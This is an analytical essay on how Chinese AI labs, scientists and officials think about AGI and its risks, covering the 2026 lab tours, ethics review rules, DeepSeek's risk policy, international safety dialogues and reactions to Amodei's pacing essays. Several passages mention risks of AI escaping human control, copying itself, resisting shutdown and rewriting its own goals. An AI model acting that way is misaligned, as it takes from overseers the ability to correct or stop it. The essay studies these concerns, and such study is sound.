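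Several writers and researchers who toured Chinese labs together in spring 2026 published accounts of the trip. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls Chinese companies ideal "fast-followers", good at solving problems that others have shown can be solved. Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, writes in *Mandate of AI* (2026) that almost nobody in the labs thought they were level with Silicon Valley.

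A lab several months behind the leader can see what goes wrong with the leader's systems before it builds anything as capable, so its staff may feel less responsible for unknown dangers. This would also explain European scepticism, since most European companies are behind too.

But followers also have a reason to worry more, because they have no say in what the leader does. Neither the interviews nor the visits show which effect is stronger. Researchers could test this by surveying staff about how far behind they think their company is, then checking whether those who feel closest to the lead worry more.

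### Who is supposed to think about the consequences

Many of the people the visitors met were PhD students in their mid-twenties on internships of a year or two. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter whose author visited 11 labs with the group, reports that few of them thought much about what their work would do to society. Several cheerfully defined AGI as AI that "can replace me". They agreed that AI should not do harm but thought the government should ensure this. Lambert found that questions about long-term social risks often simply confused people.

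The three writers explain the researchers' reluctance differently. Interconnected points out that an ordinary researcher in China has few ways to influence policy and therefore little reason to spend time on it. Wang describes an unwritten social contract in which companies build AI and the state decides what it is for. Lambert first attributed the reluctance to humility, then corrected his article to say that the researchers had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change.

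All three were describing the same trip, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be. They also compared Chinese interns with the Western researchers who appear on podcasts and lobby politicians. Junior engineers in California, who mostly do neither, would be a fairer comparison.

A person can also leave safety to the government and still be afraid of AI. Wang suspects that the answer about being replaced was a safe one to give foreigners who might write it down. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs wrote to Lambert that staff had probably hidden their rivalries from a visitor. The reader also complained that an engineering mindset and "power" often crowded out thinking about society and morality, which suggests that this reader doesn't find such questions confusing.

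Older evidence suggests that Chinese institutions separate technical AI research from work on AI ethics. In 2021 MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* described a group of specialists in AI ethics that included Duan Weiwen, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Guo Rui, at Renmin University. The state's main fund for social science paid for some of this research. Zhu's review of Chinese articles on AI ethics found hardly any by scientists, though it covered only social-science journals. Zeng Yi, who works on both brain-inspired AI and its ethics, is a prominent exception.

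American labs also have separate teams for safety and policy. The important difference may be whether those teams work in the same building as the engineers and talk to them, as Field's participants from companies said their colleagues did.

### Funding, promotion and ethics review

Career incentives are a plausible explanation, but there is very little evidence for it. Tse says Chinese researchers gain more prestige from top international conferences than from Chinese-only journals. Chinese and Western academics therefore often face the same reviewers. If those reviewers dislike speculation about superintelligence, researchers in both places have the same reason to avoid it.

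The divide between universities and companies may also be weaker in China. According to Interconnected, universities lack the computing power their students need, so professors send them to company labs, which let them publish with their universities. Many of the people building Chinese models are therefore still academics in some sense. By contrast, Lambert says that OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships.

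None of this shows how Chinese funders or promotion committees treat researchers who work on catastrophic risk. Some technical leaders told Lambert that more original research would require new incentives, but originality is different from concern about risk. A better test would be to follow young researchers with similar publication records and see whether those who moved into safety won fewer grants or waited longer for promotion.

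China's trial *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review*, in force since December 2023, require universities, institutes and companies to set up an ethics committee of at least seven members if their AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of some projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk.

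In the United States, by contrast, review boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, under the federal rule on research with human subjects. On paper, then, China asks its AI researchers to consider harm to society more than the United States does. This seems inconsistent with the idea that Chinese rules make researchers less concerned, unless they stop thinking about such harm once the committee approves their work.

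Committees may also do very little. MERICS found in 2021, before the current rules, that few Chinese companies had turned their ethical principles into procedures. The facial-recognition company Megvii had an ethics committee, but one of its listed members said he had never joined it.

### What Chinese companies say about AGI

Thompson recalls that several experts long insisted that China's government and labs were not "AGI-pilled", meaning that they did not take the prospect of AGI seriously. Whether or not this is true of the government, it no longer describes the heads of the leading companies, and for some it was already wrong in 2024. The newsletter High Capacity quotes Liang as saying that year, "Our destination is AGI." It also quotes Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, as saying that his company's original goal was to explore what AGI ultimately is. Yang Zhilin named Moonshot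 AI after the idea of a "moonshot".

Liang was still making the same case in 2026, repeatedly telling investors that he was committed to AGI, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in June that he wanted to establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in a September 2025 speech at the company's Apsara conference, calling AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

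They also talk about AI that improves itself. In Huxiu's transcript, Liang expects progress from today's agents to systems that keep learning, then to a "singularity" in which models improve themselves, and only then to robots. His view, at least, contradicts the common claim that Chinese scientists expect human-level intelligence to come through robots. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Yao calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". OpenAI has a very similar ambition, since its chief scientist has made automated research a priority.

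"AGI" can mean something fairly modest. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that Chinese labs define it as AI "smart enough to do human work". Someone who defines AGI this way will naturally think of lost jobs before human extinction. The LessWrong post similarly gives the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu's speech is a clear exception.

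### What Chinese companies say about its dangers

Chinese companies have said less about risk than about their goals, but the gap has narrowed. Zhipu joined an international set of safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and Alibaba and DeepSeek signed the December 2024 pledge on AI *anquan*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of the pledge in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", and that five more companies signed it. DeepSeek reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results.

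On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on "systemic" risks. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk management policy; stricter review for open release of its strongest models") (Liu Xiaojie, 2026) lists the four dangers the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes people becoming unable to modify a model or shut it down.

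For each danger, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones. The rules below are for releasing a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own computers.

| Level | How capable the new model is in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best models available only through controlled services | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
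| L3 | At least equal to the best models of any kind | Evidence of an ample margin of safety, and approval by the ethics committee |

These levels suit a company that is catching up. If a more capable model is already free to download, releasing a weaker one may add little danger. But the levels depend on what other companies release, so a model that would have been L2 one month could be L1 the next if a rival released a stronger one. Safety would then depend heavily on the tests that even L1 models must pass.

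DeepSeek may have been thinking of regulators as well as its own concerns. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists essentially the same four dangers and also calls them systemic. The ethics committee has at least seven members, the minimum that Chinese review rules require. California also requires large developers to publish such policies, so this kind of outside pressure is not unique to China.

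American labs still go further in public. Liu Xiaojie notes that in November 2026 OpenAI said it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed training its next model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself. In Liu's description, DeepSeek's policy allows it to delay or stop a release, with no mention of pausing training.

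These are statements by companies and their leaders, and ordinary staff may think differently. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote a blog post in September 2026 that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) quotes his prediction that within a year AI would match him at his speciality, writing the low-level code that runs models efficiently. He feared a future in which a few companies controlled the best AI, and he especially distrusted Anthropic. He kept working because he thought other companies would end his career even if he stopped, writing that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

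His post shows that at least one engineer at a leading Chinese lab had thought hard about what AI might do to society, although the visitors had met few who seemed to have done so just months earlier. It does not show how many colleagues agree with him. He cut short a passage about a communist future because he worried about the censors, and the same worry may keep others from writing at all.

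## How Western arguments about AI risk reached China

The four dangers in DeepSeek's policy match a European list almost exactly, and the 2021 paper on AGI by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues borrows heavily from Nick Bostrom. Chinese scientists may have learned to fear advanced AI from Western scientists. If so, the views of those who speak most about the danger are a poor guide to what their colleagues think, because most of those colleagues have had far less contact with the people who make these arguments.

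### Books, news and careers abroad

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in English in 2014 and in Chinese a year later. The book could reach scientists who had never met a Western safety researcher, and the 2021 paper shows that at least a few of them read it closely.

Interviews and news reports reach China faster, because Chinese outlets soon translate them. On 8 September 2026 the American news site Axios reported a warning from three Anthropic researchers that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. By the morning of 10 September a state-run Chinese website was carrying a report about it from the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. The headline, as translated by Cowhig (2026), described it as a "Doomsday Warning". An engineer in Beijing could therefore read about the risk of extinction without travelling abroad.

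Many scientists have worked in both China and the West, which makes it hard to date their first contact with Western ideas. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI, joined HP Labs in Silicon Valley in 1995 and returned to China four years later to help establish Microsoft's business there. He had American colleagues long before he was invited to a meeting about AI risk.

### Joint statements and closed meetings

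Organised contact grew quickly in 2023. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi signed it, as did other leading Chinese academics and some industry leaders. Signatories could disagree about how likely extinction is and what to do about it, because the statement covers neither.

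In October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists met in Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao helped to convene. In a joint letter, they called for coordinated action to keep uncontrolled AI development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity". At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they issued a statement on red lines. That May, Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan were among those who wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control", as Singer and colleagues recount.

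Governments joined the discussion at Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain invited China despite considerable controversy, and China signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist based in Canada, to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. Zeng sat on its advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped to write it.

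Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that Brian Tse heads, connects the two sides by convening safety discussions in China and writing in English about Chinese safety work. Foreigners therefore learn about Chinese concern partly from an organisation that is trying to increase that concern. Its reports may still be accurate, but it will naturally know the worried scientists better than the indifferent ones.

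Arguments from private meetings sometimes reach the Chinese public. Bit Wise reports that soon after the Beijing dialogue, three of its participants spoke on a panel for The Intellectual, a Chinese non-profit that publishes on science. Zhang Hongjiang said he had been surprised to hear, at a closed-door AI meeting, that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes into safety. He asked whether 10% or 15% of AI research and development spending should go into safety, since "this technology may also lead to human extinction". He did not say who had made the comparison with nuclear power, so it may not have come from a Westerner.

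The three panellists had attended the same dialogue but disagreed about whether companies should let anyone download their models. Zhang wanted every model to pass a safety certification before release. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, thought the decision depended on a company's business strategy, with the leaders keeping their models closed and the companies in third or fourth place opening theirs. Xue favoured openness and argued that people who intend harm will find a way to cause it with either kind of model.

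### How China got its own safety institute

At Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. According to Singer and colleagues, several well-connected Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart because it would give them a formal place in international talks.

The idea came up publicly at BAAI's annual conference in June 2024. Several Chinese panellists, responding to Max Tegmark, a prominent American advocate of AI safety, were enthusiastic about setting up such an institute. The next month the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, which some people took as a sign that top leaders cared about the most advanced systems.

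A competition followed in which groups in Beijing and Shanghai founded institutions, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" in a speech at the United Nations. Months passed without an official announcement.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Its founders joined existing institutions into a network, as Canada, France and India had done, rather than building a new agency like Britain's. This meant the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. Tsinghua University, where Yao, Xue and the former vice minister Fu Ying all work, supplied the association's address and telephone number. Fu promoted the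 association publicly, although its website did not mention her.

Foreign ideas about AI risk changed as they reached China. A document from the launch called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, an idea familiar to Western safety researchers. But in an English-language article about the launch, Fu disagreed with Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models might be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Many of the leading developers of open models are in China, so this view of AI safety also suited the country's industry.

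"Safety" comes before "development" in the association's English name but after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners and development at home.

When Singer and colleagues studied the association in mid-2025, it seemed to have no staff, researchers or budget, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. Singer and colleagues conclude that the Chinese government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. Such an organisation could represent Chinese scientists in Paris without communicating with most of them.

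### Imported, home-grown or put into new words

Contact with the West could have played at least three roles in Chinese concern about AI risk. It could have created the concern, only brought together scientists who had independently reached similar conclusions, or given people who were already worried new words for their concerns. The order of events helps to decide between these possibilities.

| Year | Chinese writing and policy | Meetings and joint statements |
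|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Huang's essay on a "superbrain" | |
| 2018 | Zhou Zhihua argues that nobody should attempt AGI | |
| 2019 | Fu leads work on principles that call for controllable AI | |
| 2021 | Huang and Gao's AGI paper; the science ministry's norms ask that AI always stay under human control | |
| 2023 | Research on aligning AI with human intentions increases | Extinction statement, Oxford, Bletchley |
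| 2024 | The Party leadership calls for oversight of AI safety | Beijing dialogue, *Science* article, BAAI panel |
| 2025 | CnAISDA begins work | Paris summit |

Chinese scientists had already published this concern before the meetings of 2023, so the meetings can't have created it. According to Singer and colleagues, worries about catastrophe had appeared among Chinese technical experts by the late 2010s. In Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, respondents, most of whom did not work in AI, mentioned uncontrollability more often than any other risk of strong AI.

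These dates are much weaker evidence against the idea that the arguments arrived through books. Huang published his essay after *Superintelligence* had appeared. The 2021 paper is the clearest case of a worry imported from abroad, but it was published about two years before the diplomats met at Bletchley.

Zhang Bo's complaint that neural networks are unreliable is the best candidate for a home-grown worry, because an engineer could arrive at it by using them, without reading any philosophy. But he had spent time in the United States, where researchers make much the same complaint. When the same systems fail in the same ways everywhere, people in different countries are likely to notice, so similar ideas don't prove that either side copied the other.

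Gao is one of the few scientists whose statements from before and after the wave of meetings can be compared. In the 2021 paper, he and his co-authors feared an AGI that would design the rules of its own evolution. In December 2026 he expressed almost the same worry, saying restrictions should target systems that rewrite their own goals. By then the people around him were calling the subject "recursive self-improvement", a standard term among Western AI companies.

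For the scientists who speak most about AI risk, the third possibility best fits the events of 2023 and 2024. Contact with Western researchers gave them shared terms such as "red lines" for worries that some had held for years, though those worries had come partly from Western books. Singer and colleagues suggest that taking part in international forums also made AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy, which may have mattered more than the shared terms. A professor who has signed a statement with some of the most famous scientists in the field sounds less eccentric when discussing human extinction with an official.

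Researchers could check this by comparing people who attended the first dialogues with colleagues of similar age and standing who did not. If the meetings created concern, attendees should have expressed more worry in their papers and speeches afterwards. If attendees only learned new terms, they should have used those terms more without expressing more worry.

### What became of effective altruism

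Effective altruism's ideas did not spread well in China. The movement tries to work out how people can do the most good, and its members funded much of the early work on AI risk in the West. In 2023, a writer in China wrote on an English-language forum that the movement's Chinese members had spent at least five years trying to build a field of AI safety and had failed.

According to this account, most people in the movement's Chinese forums were foreigners or lived abroad, and they mainly repeated or translated Western material. The writer knew of one significant safety organisation, Concordia AI, and one technical alignment group, whose founder paid all its costs personally.

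The writer did not think Chinese people found AI risk strange. Colleagues called it interesting and said they would consider changing jobs if a company paid well for solving it, but then they shrugged and went back to work. The appeal to altruism put people off, because many thought it naive to volunteer or to go to university to change the world. The writer advised separating AI safety from the rest of the movement's ideas.

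This is one person's impression, and a reader complained at the time that it offered almost no evidence. It also seems to have missed work by people outside the movement. Singer and colleagues find that Chinese technical research on AI safety had noticeably increased by 2023, including long surveys of methods for aligning AI with what people want.

The writer's prediction that there would still be no field five years later now looks wrong. Seventeen companies signed the December 2024 pledge, which Singer and colleagues describe as a domestic version of the commitments from the Seoul summit. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

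But the writer seems to have been right about who could spread the idea. A Turing Award winner, a former vice minister and the heads of state-backed laboratories spread it after volunteers had failed to. They could present safety as a matter of engineering and national interest, and people could agree with them without accepting a foreign moral philosophy.

### AGI as a contest over narrative

Other influential Chinese scientists distrust the American story about AI. Song-Chun Zhu, who runs a state-backed AGI programme, argued in January 2025 that the race to general AI is also a struggle for "control of the narrative" (Yuan, 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*).

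Zhu objects to the claim that general AI depends on huge amounts of data, computing power and advanced chips, and that countries other than the United States therefore cannot compete. He argues that believing this helps make it true. People lose confidence, and companies outside the United States invest more cautiously and innovate more slowly. Meanwhile, international capital flows to American companies and funds more research, which widens the gap. Zhu wants China to stop imitating the West and build general AI from what he calls "small data, big tasks", with machines that have their own values and find their own tasks.

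DeepSeek released its R1 model in the same month. Its success supports half of this argument, because a Chinese company had become competitive despite American restrictions on chips. But R1 was a large language model, the kind of system that Zhu thinks Chinese companies have copied too eagerly.

Zhu was not attacking warnings about AI's dangers, and he even says that his own test for general AI, modelled on tests of infant development, would help with safety and governance. But others can easily extend his argument about chips to say that claims that AI is too dangerous for everyone to build can also serve American interests. His career also shows that long contact with the West doesn't guarantee agreement, since he was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, before he returned to China in 2020.

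By mid-2026 Chinese state media were making the extended argument. In June, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, attacked Anthropic's 14 May policy paper. The newspaper complained that the company had advised Washington to slow down China's AI instead of calling for cooperation.

Chinese readers can see this motive stated openly in Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which argues that democracies must lead in AI and that America should avoid making it easier for the Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese scientist could share all of the company's fears about AI and still be unwilling to endorse its plan.

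### The response to the 2026 pacing proposal

The suspicion peaked in September. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He argues that investing in safety is no longer enough, and that capabilities must improve more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him.

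In the essay, Amodei wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need Chinese cooperation. This was hard to reconcile with his other positions on China. He warned that a Chinese lead would put the world in "grave danger", and he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

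Officials and state media responded within days. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial on 13 September, three days after reporting on the Anthropic researchers' doomsday warning. The next day, a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argued that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop were both trying to contain China. *GT Economic Investigates* (Global Times, 2026) suggested that the companies calling for restraint had a commercial motive, noting that they were still buying computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares.

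A company can gain from a warning that is true, so its commercial motives don't show whether AI is safe. The commercial explanation also fits badly with what staff were doing. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the US government for rules to slow development, according to a New York Times report that Cowhig reproduces, and one Anthropic researcher had resigned over the companies' conduct. The objection about chips is harder to answer. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

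Beijing had not rejected the underlying fears. In the same period, it published a third edition of its AI safety framework, covering autonomous agents, cyber threats from advanced models and AI that improves itself. *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. In July, Xi Jinping had said in the same speech both that AI must always remain under human control and that countries should not stretch the idea of national security too far, according to *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026).

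The evidence so far is about the state. A forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei published a second essay, shows more clearly what scientists thought. Tsinghua and two universities outside the mainland hosted it, and its theme mentioned an "era of human-machine symbiosis" (人机共生), according to Xie (2026), *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"). Zeng had already written symbiosis into the Beijing principles of 2019, so not all the vocabulary in these discussions comes from the West.

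*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Gao told the forum that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace of development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory accident reporting. Xue was more cautious and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed its limits.

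Gong said AI is an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that its risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. From these similar premises, Gong concludes that rules like those for aircraft are enough, while Amodei concludes that developers need more time. They seem to disagree about whether safety engineering can keep up with AI, which can't be settled from the history of aviation.

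Their policy proposals also overlapped somewhat. Amodei's second essay proposes a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and Gao would restrict systems that rewrite their own goals. A headline about Chinese leaders rejecting a slowdown would miss this overlap. The speakers also faced constraints. By December the government had been criticising Amodei's plan for months, so they risked nothing at home by rejecting it. Xue's caution is a little more informative because it didn't help the official case.

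### Why leaders can sound alike while most researchers don't change

Joint statements make their signatories sound alike because everyone signs the same text. Organisers also invite people who are likely to be interested, and the same people meet again at the next event. Yao, Xue and Zeng appear repeatedly in the history of these contacts. Counting each statement, article and panel separately would make a small group seem larger than it is.

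International dialogues between senior scientists would barely change the average opinion among a country's AI researchers, even if the meetings were very persuasive. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI researchers, and 2,000 of them worry about losing control of AI. Twenty senior scientists attend the dialogues, and the number of them who worry rises from 4 to 18. Concern among all 10,000 researchers would rise only from 20% to 20.14%, but a foreigner who hears only from those twenty would see it rise from 20% to 90%.

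Ideas could still spread downwards from such a group, because lab heads influence what their staff work on and companies that sign pledges need someone to run the tests. But the visitors who toured Chinese labs in spring 2026, nearly three years after the extinction statement, met few young researchers who had thought much about what AI would do to society. They saw no sign in those conversations that the dialogues had changed ordinary researchers' minds.

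Researchers may also become worried about AI without the dialogues. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, published his post on 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, but his fear came from watching AI get better at his own job. Irene Zhang reports that he expected to become something like a "mecha pilot" who steers AI agents, and that he wanted everyone to have open, cheap access to the most advanced AI. Concern about AI could grow quickly among engineers who share his distrust of Anthropic, even if they have no sympathy for the Western companies that warn about it.
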